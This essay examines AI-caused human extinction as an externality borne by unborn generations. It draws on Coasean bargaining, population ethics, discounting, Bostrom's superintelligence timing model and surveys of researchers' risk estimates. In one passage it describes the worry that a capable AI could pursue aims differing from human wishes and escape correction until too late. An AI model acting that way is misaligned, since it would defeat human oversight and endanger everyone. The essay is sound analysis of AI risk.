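# Future generations as uncounted bearers of AI extinction risk

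## What extinction would take away, and who would bear it

If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) caused human extinction, about eight billion people would die, and everyone who would otherwise have lived after them would never exist. Economists have a standard account of why people take too many risks when others bear the losses, and a few now apply it to those later generations. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, did so in a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). By this reasoning, the companies that build AI and the governments that oversee them give extinction risk too little weight because most of the people with a stake in the outcome do not exist yet and cannot object.

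### Private loss and social cost

A man has a heap of dry garden waste in August. Hauling it to the dump costs $100. Burning it costs nothing, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the fire spreads and destroys his shed, worth $20,000, and his neighbours' houses, worth $2 million in total. If that happens, the private loss, meaning what the decision-maker loses, is $20,000, and the social cost, meaning what everyone who counts loses, is $2,020,000. He burns the waste because the $100 he saves is more than his own expected loss of $20, even though the expected loss to him and his neighbours together is $2,020. The neighbours' $2 million loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the decision and that the price of the activity does not reflect.

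Even if he is fond of his neighbours, the calculation favours the same choice unless he cares about their houses nearly as much as his own money. The neighbours can change the calculation by offering to pay the dump fee. They can also sue him afterwards, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes some of the $2 million a potential cost to him.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies forecasts about AI, made the same point about AI developers in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. This person values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Cancelling the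 project would be a huge blow to their career, so they deploy the model. If they also expect a rival to deploy something similar anyway, holding back achieves even less.

### Disaster and extinction

Economists mostly study losses that end. In a depression or a war output falls and people suffer, and afterwards the survivors rebuild. Leigh separates this from extinction with a formula that adds up wellbeing over time:

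W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here W is social welfare, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time t. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing at rate ρ. The integral covers all future time, and E averages over possible futures, weighted by their probability. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A disaster short of extinction lowers u(c_t) for a while, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so later years add nothing to W, however rich they would have been.

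In a made-up example, an ordinary year is worth 100 units of wellbeing and future years are not discounted. A catastrophe that halves wellbeing for 20 years then removes 1,000 units. Extinction today removes 1,000,000 if humanity would otherwise have lasted 10,000 years. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction is therefore as bad, in expectation, as a certainty of the 20-year catastrophe.

We can't use the formula to decide whether the years after everyone now alive has died ought to count, because including those years in the sum already assumes that they should.

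*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), uses a similar formula with a probability in place of the on-off switch. If society uses a dangerous AI for T years at a yearly extinction risk of δ, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). At 1% a year, a value Jones admits he made up for illustration, the chance of surviving 40 years of use is about 67%. The AI also speeds up economic growth, and Jones asks how long a planner who cares about everyone should keep it running. In the simplest version of his model, population size and the discount rate don't affect the answer, because each scales the gain from growth and the loss from extinction by the same factor.

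They cancel because everyone in the model shares both the growth and the danger. The man with the bonfire, however, keeps the whole saving but bears only about 1% of the loss. The case for underpricing depends on AI developers being more like him than like Jones's planner.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished disaster from extinction by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. He thought most people would choose the step from peace to the 99% war. They are right if we compare only the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill another 80 million.

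Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because of what the survivors and their descendants could go on to do. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a single day, civilization so far would fill less than a second.

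He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mind the loss of all the happiness that later people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would mind extinction, without needing to add up missing lives, because the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie ahead.

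### Who carries the risk

The AI developers and investors who make the decisions also bear the risk of extinction. If an AI system kills everyone, they lose their lives, their families and their investments, which is as large a private loss as any individual can suffer. If things go well, they collect an outsized share of the profits.

Everyone else alive would also lose the rest of their lives, in exchange for a smaller share of the gains and very little say. AI experts see a similar mismatch in AI risks more generally. In late 2025, 272 of them rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments and other governance bodies.

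A catastrophe would also kill people who are not yet born but will be born whether or not anyone prevents it. Suppose it comes in 2040. If nobody prevents it, a girl born in 2030 will die at about ten. She cannot take part in a decision made in 2026, but she clearly stands to lose the rest of her life. The later the catastrophe comes, the more people will be in her position.

Merely possible people will exist only if humanity avoids extinction. If humanity would otherwise have a long future, they far outnumber everyone else. They are also the hardest group to describe as bearing a loss, because if a catastrophe ended humanity in 2040, the generation of 2060 would never exist to suffer from it. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, the absence of these people is an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone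 who exists or will exist anyway, so their absence is no loss.

### How likely experts think it is

The worry is that a very capable system, even without malice, could pursue an aim that differs from what people want, and do so well enough that people correct it too late.

The best-known estimate comes from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*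 (2026) notes. Rewording the question did not change the median much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method lists four versions, one with a median of 10% and the others with 5%.

The question is a little too broad for an argument about people who never exist, because it also covers humans permanently losing control of their future, and those humans might still have children. The typical estimate for extinction alone can therefore be no higher than 5%. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

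Newer surveys mostly measure something other than the probability of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a view about policy and gives no probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reported that 40% of national security specialists surveyed in 2026 saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. Ten million deaths, about one in 800 of the people alive, would be a horrifying disaster but would leave S_t at 1.

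When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, only 3% named existential risk, by the count in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (April 2026). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the findings as "a very different story" from the public focus on existential threats. This fits with the 2023 result better than it first appears to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something far more likely to happen.

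Public statements about the risk of extinction from AI have become blunter. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a sentence, reproduced in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

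Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes this figure and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

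Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods and rest on different conditions. They also come from people who chose to speak up that week, and a researcher who thought the risk was 0.1% had less reason to do so. Such self-selection can matter a lot. The audience at a 2026 Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% beforehand, ten times the median in the 2023 survey, and the paper on that event lists self-selection as a likely part of the reason.

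Insurers can price a house fire because long records put the yearly chance at about 1 in 300. No such record exists for extinction, but the argument that its risk is underpriced requires only a probability too large to ignore. The median estimate among published AI researchers is 5%, which is hard to ignore even if part of it covers disempowerment.

### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

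1. The loss counts. If extinction prevents future lives, their absence is a real loss, and people who make risky decisions ought to give it weight.
2. No present party bears it. Developers, investors and the public can lose their own lives and the things they care about, but none of them loses the lives that later people would have had.
3. Bargaining and prices miss it. People who do not exist cannot pay a developer to be more careful, and they cannot buy or sell anything that would make their interest in survival show up in a market.
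4. Discounting hides it. When governments do try to count later generations, they mark down future benefits by a fixed percentage a year, and over centuries that leaves almost nothing.
5. The resulting gap is large. The social cost of extinction exceeds the private loss of the people who take the risk by enough to change which risks look worth taking.

If all five premises hold, AI developers answer for too little of the loss that extinction would cause, and will take more risk than they would if they had to answer for all of it. Someone who rejects the first premise has to give up the claim about future generations, but can still think that developers give too little weight to the other eight billion people alive. The premises can fail separately, so each needs its own test. The first to test is the claim that the loss counts, which depends on whether people who never exist can lose anything.

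## Can people who never exist be victims?

The neighbours in the bonfire example can lose their houses and say what the houses were worth. Extinction would have eight billion victims like them, but the first premise also requires the absence of later people to be a loss, even though those people would never exist to suffer it.

### Poisoned water, changed births and extinction

Suppose a company buries toxic waste in cheap drums in 2026. The drums leak in 2226, and a ten-year-old girl who drinks the water falls ill. She was born 190 years after the company acted, but she is as much a victim as the neighbours are. If the company had used better drums, she would have been healthy. It saved money in a way that harmed her, so the word "externality" fits.

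This assumes that the same girl would have been born whichever drums the company bought. Over 200 years that is almost certainly false. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a day later, they would probably have had a different child. A decision about waste changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these changes spread between families. Crespi (2011) concludes in *What’s Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?* that any present decision eventually leads to entirely different people being born. If the company had bought better drums, then, the girl would never have existed. As long as her life is worth living despite the illness, the company's choice has not made her worse off. Crespi thinks this undermines the usual reason for protecting the environment, our duty to future generations, at least on conventional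 ethical premises.

Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* illustrates what philosophers call the non-identity problem with a simple case. Clare knows that if she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live only to forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most of us think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, the child who dies at forty has lost nothing by her choice, because that child would not have existed if she had waited.

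Government policy raises the same puzzle on a larger scale. A country that depletes its resources may leave its people in 2226 much poorer than the different people a thriftier policy would have produced. This is hard to call an externality, since no individual is poorer than he or she would otherwise have been. Still, people in 2226 live with the consequences, just as the girl lives with an illness that a doctor could trace to the drums.

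In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer uses a case he calls Happy Eve to illustrate the difficulty of counting people who never exist as victims. You can press a button that makes Eve come into existence and live happily for 60 years, without benefiting or harming anyone else. If you don't press it, Eve never exists, and Pummer denies that there can be "ghostly" complaints on her behalf. If he is right, the people whom extinction prevents from existing are not its victims, and the ordinary concept of an externality doesn't cover them.

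### What the missing lives are worth

Many people think human extinction would be a terrible tragedy, but they agree much less about why, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Most of the disagreement is about whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson thought that people who never exist can't be victims. He wrote in 1973 that he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. This idea underlies the person-affecting view, and it has strong common-sense support. A couple who could have a happy child but choose not to do nothing wrong, even though the child would have enjoyed decades of life. If every possible happy person had a claim on us, most fertile adults would be failing someone most of the time.

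Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for three years in agony. On a strict person-affecting view, conceiving the child makes the outcome no worse, because the child will exist only if they conceive it. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion, and Narveson didn't either.

The usual repair is the procreation asymmetry, which says we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Pummer can explain the difference. If you create a miserable Eve, she suffers and has a complaint against you, whereas a happy Eve who is never created has none. But any long human future will include some lives of terrible suffering. If those lives count against it and the happy ones count for nothing, then painless extinction would be an improvement.

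Pummer avoids implying a duty to end humanity by holding that the happiness in a life can justify creating it but never requires anyone to do so. This seems to me the most attractive way to keep the asymmetry. However, it doesn't support the first premise, because a justification for letting humanity continue is not a reason to ensure that it does.

*Against person-affecting views* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) gives an example that is harder to answer. Everyone alive is sterilized, so there will be no future generations. Most people are unhappy about this but carry on with their lives. The last generation ends up slightly happier overall than it would have been, because it doesn't have to raise children. On a person-affecting view, the sterilization is then a change for the better, and the end of the species doesn't count against it.

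The total view gives full weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. It also explains why Clare should wait to have a child, since 80 good years are better than 40. And it avoids a logical problem with neutrality, the view that creating a happy person is neither better nor worse than not creating them. Suppose Eve could have either 60 or 80 happy years. If creating her is exactly as good as not creating her in both cases, the two lives must be equally good, but the longer one is plainly better.

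Someone who wants to stay neutral can reply that a world with Eve and a world without her can't be ranked against each other. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can prevent real harms from counting, an objection that Johann Frick discusses in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). If a change harms an existing person and also creates a new one, we may no longer be able to call it worse overall. Extinction combines eight billion deaths with a vast number of supposedly neutral absences, so even the deaths might not be enough for us to call it worse.

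The hardest case for the total view is what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 100 units each have a total of 1,000 billion units. Two thousand billion people whose lives are worth one unit each, and so barely worth living, have a total of 2,000 billion. On the total view, the second world is therefore better, and adding more such people would make it better still. Owen Clifton raises a related objection in an abstract published by Queen's University. A dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total view can't explain why losing a utopian future would matter terribly and losing a dystopian one would not.

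Critical-level views are an attempt to keep the arithmetic and lose the repugnant conclusion. Adding a person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing exceeds some level above zero:

V = Σ (uᵢ − c)

Here uᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of person i and c is the critical level. With c at 10, a life worth one unit counts as −9, and no number of such lives can outweigh a flourishing population. Clare should still wait. But adding a decent life can now count as bad. Adding 1,000 people with lives worth 5 units each comes to −5,000, while adding 100 people in misery, at −20 each, comes to −3,000. On this view, it would be better to create the hundred miserable people than the thousand whose lives are worth living, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

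A hypothetical future of one trillion people shows what these views imply for extinction. Ninety-nine percent have lives worth 12 units, and the other 10 billion have miserable lives worth −20.

| View | Calculation (billions of units) | Value of the lives that extinction would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 990 × 12 − 10 × 20 | +11,680 |
| Strict person-affecting view | none of them count | 0 |
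| Asymmetry, with happy lives counting for nothing | −10 × 20 | −200 |
| Critical level of 10 | 990 × 2 − 10 × 30 | +1,680 |
| Critical level of 15 | −990 × 3 − 10 × 35 | −3,320 |

The people and their lives are the same in every row, but the result ranges from an enormous loss to a considerable gain. On an average view, the result would depend on whether these people would be better off than the average person so far, so how bad extinction is would depend partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

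Each of these views has consequences that most people reject, so having such consequences is not enough to rule one out. Someone unsure which view is right might weight each by its probability. Giving the total view a 1-in-10 chance would then contribute 1,168 billion units, far more than any doubts about the asymmetry could cancel. But this method assumes that a unit on one view is worth the same as a unit on another, and nobody has a convincing way to convert between them. It also means that the view with the largest numbers nearly always determines the result.

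### Loss without a victim

A defender of the first premise can concede that people who never exist aren't victims and still say that the world is worse without them. Clare's case is the best evidence that an outcome can be worse without a victim. Nearly everyone thinks the outcome is worse if she doesn't wait, even though it is worse for nobody.

Clare's case shows that a loss doesn't need a victim, but not that an empty world is a loss. Clare will have a child either way, so we compare one child's life with another's, whereas in an extinction we compare lives with no lives. Someone can consistently think that whoever exists should be as well off as possible and have no opinion on whether anyone should exist.

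In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek challenge the assumption that nonexistence cannot harm merely possible people. They draw on a claim from Parfit's late work that coming into existence can be good for a person even if it is not better for that person than never existing. We can say your life is good for you without imagining that you were waiting to exist before it began. I find this persuasive about benefits but much less so about losses, because when a person never exists, nobody has gone without a life.

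Economists have a more practical approach that doesn't require identifying a victim. They compare the decision-maker's choice with the one a planner would make to maximize a social welfare function, a formula that ranks whole outcomes. If the formula ranks populations of different sizes, extinction lowers welfare by some amount, and the external cost is the part of that loss that the developer doesn't bear.

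The formula does require a zero point, however. Economists are used to ignoring it because in most problems they can add the same constant to everyone's wellbeing in every year without changing their advice. That stops being true once some years have no people, because those years contribute zero whatever the constant is.

In the earlier example, an ordinary year was worth 100 units, halving wellbeing for 20 years meant a loss of 1,000, and extinction meant a loss of 1,000,000 over 10,000 years. If the zero point moves up by 90, an ordinary year is worth 10. The 20-year catastrophe is still a loss of 1,000, because wellbeing still falls by 50 units a year, but extinction is a loss of only 100,000. If the zero point moves up by another 20, an ordinary year is worth −10 and extinction becomes a gain of 100,000. The constant that sets the zero point therefore acts as a critical level, even if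 an economist chose it for convenience, so anyone who calculates the social cost of extinction takes a position in population ethics, intentionally or not.

### What living people would lose

Another approach keeps the ordinary concept of a victim and considers what the end of humanity would take from people who are already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live out your natural life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that you would still be horrified, and that much of what you do would start to seem pointless. For example, it is hard to stay motivated to look for a cancer cure that will take fifty years if there will be no patients. In a second version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Scheffler thinks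 apathy and despair would spread even though nobody would die early.

If he is right, much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Handfield, in *A good exit*, also thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks that impartial reasons may exist too, but that they will eventually favour hastening extinction.

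Counting only living people's interest in posterity makes the premise easier to defend but shrinks the loss. Eight billion people's interest may be large, but it doesn't grow with the number of people who could exist later. The despair in Scheffler's examples also comes from knowing that the end is near. If an AI system killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would spend thirty years in a world without children. Their wish that humanity go on would be unfulfilled, but whether that harms people who never learn of it is an old dispute.

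Frick's answer, which does not depend on anyone's feelings, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. If you properly value such a thing, you are disposed to see that it survives, but you don't have to want as many such things as possible. The account fits the sterilization case well, and it is attractive because it lets us have a reason to preserve humanity without a reason to have more children.

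Frick's view fits the case for underpricing less well. A painting is not twice as valuable because it will hang for twice as long, and a humanity of ten million may have the same final value as a humanity of ten billion. Someone who follows Frick can say that extinction is a great loss that developers ignore, but can't calculate the size of that loss from the number of missing lives. It is also unclear what we would be preserving, since philosophers use the word "humanity" in many different ways, as Finneron-Burns points out in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*. An AI that replaced us would destroy humanity in the sense of our biological species, but a sufficiently accomplished one might continue it in the sense of a civilization of rational beings.

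In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. The first two are that millions of people would never be born and that rational civilization would be lost. The other two concern people who already exist, who might suffer or die, or go through psychological trauma.

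She accepts only the two about existing people. By her test, an act is wrong only if somebody could object to the principle that permits it, and neither an unborn person nor a civilization can object. An AI company that caused extinction would therefore do something monstrously wrong to the people it killed. But extinction need not be wrong if everyone alive freely chose not to have children and was content with that.

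Contractualism therefore gives complaints against reckless AI developers to the eight billion people alive today, but not to the generations after them. Those complaints still seem like a strong reason for caution, though a weaker one if people alive today stand to gain a lot from AI.

### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but refusing it would not save them either.

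In the simplest model, people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, their yearly chance of death drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability of extinction. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

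Of course we don't have to choose between now and never. Waiting gives safety researchers time to bring the risk down, while people go on dying of other things. If p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay is then about nine years, and the risk of killing everyone at launch is still 19%. With a starting risk of 5%, the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answer is to launch at once unless safety work can cut the risk by more than about 37% a year.

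Bostrom adds complications that shift these dates without changing the overall pattern. Discounting later years and risk aversion both tend to lengthen the wait, while a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study that system directly. So in many versions the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). People who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

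Nick Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is not a policy recommendation. In the forum discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that counting only people who already exist is the correct moral stance, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The case for delay depends heavily on whom we count. In 2003 he argued that if we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

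Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that pausing AI would seriously harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. If you have cancer and someone blocks the cure until after you die, he says, that person has harmed you, even if the harm is called a "foregone benefit". He also rejects giving significant weight to potential people, because there could be more than 10²³ of them, which would make the interests of everyone alive negligible by comparison. He admits that his case for faster AI depends in large part on the risk being low.

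If only living people count, the underpricing argument loses a premise, and its conclusion could also reverse. A developer who holds back also harms others, namely the patients who die waiting. That harm could exceed the harm to others from the risk, in which case developers would be moving too slowly.

The timing model, however, overstates how many people die each year. It puts the figure at 2.5% because it turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly chance of death, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to about 6%. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so for a long delay the right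 figure lies between the two. Critics also rightly called the life expectancy of 1,400 years arbitrary, but it hardly affects the timing. Raising it to a million years shortens the nine-year delay in the example by about three months.

Most of the critics focused on what the arithmetic leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that a count of healthy life-years includes neither. In the surgery analogy, a planner decides when to operate and nobody asks the patient. Another commenter distinguished caring less about future people from "being indifferent to human extinction" as long as everyone alive is happy. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would be odd if nobody cared about later generations. Olle Häggström, who at 58 is older than most of the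 people who should wait according to the model, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the accelerationist position is abhorrent in present circumstances.

Barnett replies that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. He also cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But many more participants did find it uniquely bad when the researchers told them the future would otherwise be very good. The evidence from behaviour is also weaker than it looks, because a family that saved half its income would do nothing noticeable for humanity's survival. Its decision to spend the money is therefore little evidence of how much it would mind extinction.

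Even modest concern for future generations can make a difference. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, this delays the launch from about nine years away to about twenty and cuts the extinction risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Average life expectancy falls from roughly 910 years to 820. The people making that sacrifice are alive, so they could at least try to make a deal with the developers.

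## Why the unborn cannot bargain with AI developers

The neighbours in the bonfire example can offer to pay the man's dump fee. If $100 from them is enough to protect $2 million of houses, there may be no need to tax him, fine him or ban bonfires. The economist Ronald Coase built a famous argument on this possibility. It implies that an externality need not lead to too much risk if everyone it affects can make a deal, which challenges the claim that risk is underpriced.

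### Coase's argument

When a factory's smoke harmed people nearby, economists before Coase usually wanted to tax the owner, make him pay damages or keep the factory out of the area. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that such harm is reciprocal. One of his examples is a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbs a doctor at work. Silencing the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

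Coase's main example involves a farmer and a cattle-raiser on unfenced neighbouring land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, and three steers destroy six. Crops sell for $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means turning down as much as $3. He makes the same choice in both cases, so the law determines who pays whom but not how many steers he keeps.

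Bargaining works only if the parties can find each other, the law defines who holds which rights, bargaining costs little, and each side can make the other keep its promises. Coase knew that these conditions often fail. When they do, people can't bargain their way to the best outcome, and the rights they start with affect the result. For smoke that bothers a vast number of people, he thought government regulation might well do better than bargaining, but he warned that regulators also make mistakes and that fixing the problem often costs more than the harm itself.

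### A bargain with and without future people

Suppose that deploying an AI system would earn its developer $100 billion but cause $40 billion in expected harm to living people and $500 billion to future people. (The last figure assumes the first premise.) Deployment would then do $540 billion of expected harm for a gain of $100 billion.

If future people could join the negotiations, the system would not be deployed, regardless of who held the right to decide. If the developer had the right to deploy, everyone else could offer it more than $100 billion to hold back, and they would gain from any deal below $540 billion. If everyone else had the right to block deployment, the developer would need to offer them at least $540 billion for their consent, far more than deployment is worth to it.

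Without future people at the bargaining table, the living will pay at most $40 billion to stop the deployment, and the developer won't accept less than $100 billion. If the living have the right to block it, the developer can offer them $60 billion for their consent, and they will accept because that is more than their expected loss.

| Who bargains | Who holds the right | Deployed? | Developer | Living people | Future people | Total |
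|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Developer | No | +150 | −10 | −140 | 0 |
| Everyone | Everyone else | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The living only | Developer | Yes | +100 | −40 | −500 | −440 |
| The living only | Living people | Yes | +40 | +20 | −500 | −440 |

The first row is based on an assumed payment of $150 billion, mostly from future people. The last row shows that a veto over AI, though worth a lot to today's public, would not be enough to protect later generations, because the public does best by selling it.

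Real people may be less willing to sell a veto over AI deployment. A poor family can afford to pay very little to avoid a risk of death, yet it can refuse any sum to accept one. A veto would therefore block some deployments that the family could never afford to stop. Future people would benefit only by luck, because the family would be refusing for its own sake.

### Nobody to make an offer

Coase's conditions are already hard to meet for the eight billion people alive today, who can't all negotiate with an AI company. Each condition fails more completely for unborn people, who, unlike the living, can't form groups, elect governments or complain.

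An AI developer cannot bargain with the people of 2126 because it cannot find out who they will be. Any deal would itself change who is born, and extinction would mean that nobody is. A trustee could speak for whoever is alive in 2126, but the trustee would be a person alive today, chosen by others alive today.

The law could give unborn people a right not to face extinction, but they couldn't sell it, so in practice it would be a ban. Consider a safer AI system that would earn $100 billion, cost future people $5 billion and harm nobody alive. Future people would accept $20 billion to let it go ahead, but nobody can accept the money for them, so the system stays blocked. Without the right, a more dangerous system that costs them $500 billion goes ahead. When a rancher and a farmer can bargain, the law doesn't affect how many steers the rancher keeps, but here it decides which systems go ahead,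 so lawmakers have to work out for themselves whether the harm is closer to $5 billion or $500 billion.

Unborn people can't make or refuse offers, so AI developers can't learn from their choices as they could in an ordinary negotiation. Unborn people also can't pay, because a developer that gives up $100 billion today wants its money today, and they can't sue a developer that breaks a promise to be careful. They can't insure themselves either. A woman born in 2060 can't buy a policy in 2026, and a policy against extinction would be useless anyway, since nobody would be left to claim on it.

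In his Giblin lecture on extinction, which the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh calls unborn people "unrepresented stakeholders" because they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue or compensate us for protecting them. Their interests affect policy only through the values of people now alive. Leigh describes extinction as, in a sense, "the ultimate market failure", but he makes this part of his argument conditional on giving moral weight to future generations.

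He also gives four reasons for underinvestment in safety that have little to do with the unborn. Countries hope that others will pay for protection that benefits everyone. Companies earn more from powerful technology than from safeguards. Nobody can measure the risk well, and politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. All four would remain even if humanity were certain to have no descendants after 2100. Low spending on safety therefore doesn't show that future people's absence from the bargaining is to blame, because even the $40 billion of harm to the living may not get its due weight.

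### Parents and citizens as stand-ins

Living people could try to bargain on behalf of their descendants. In the example, they would have to value stopping the deployment at more than $100 billion. Their own safety accounts for $40 billion of that, so concern for future people would have to account for the other $60 billion. That is 12% of what future people stand to lose, or $7.50 for each of eight billion living people.

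Parents are the obvious candidates. They care about their children, who will care about their own children, and so on. Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, starts from a chain of this kind, in which the weights that people give to successive generations are

1, α, α², α³, …

If α is one half, a parent values their grandchildren's generation a quarter as much as the present one, and the tenth generation about a thousandth as much. All later generations together count as much as the present one, so to this parent, an extinction that prevents a thousand generations is about as bad as losing one more generation like their own.

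Surveys and experiments suggest that people also care about other families' descendants, so perhaps the average person would give $7.50 to stop the deployment. But one person's $7.50 doesn't stop it. If too few others pay, the deployment goes ahead, and if enough others pay, it stops anyway. Everyone who cares about humanity's future benefits when it stops, including those who paid nothing, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

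The economist Amartya Sen called this the isolation paradox. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) distinguishes it from a milder difficulty he calls the assurance problem, in which people are happy to pay as long as others do, so they only need to trust each other. In the isolation paradox, each person would rather keep the money even if everyone else paid, although they would all prefer that everyone pay than that nobody does. Trust won't fix that, but a compulsory tax will, and everyone has a reason to vote for it.

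The American economist Stephen Marglin made a similar point in 1963. As Robinson (1990) recounts in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Marglin and Otto Eckstein argued that people want governments to give the future more weight than people themselves give it in their private spending. A man who saves very little for posterity can sincerely support a law that makes everyone, including him, save more.

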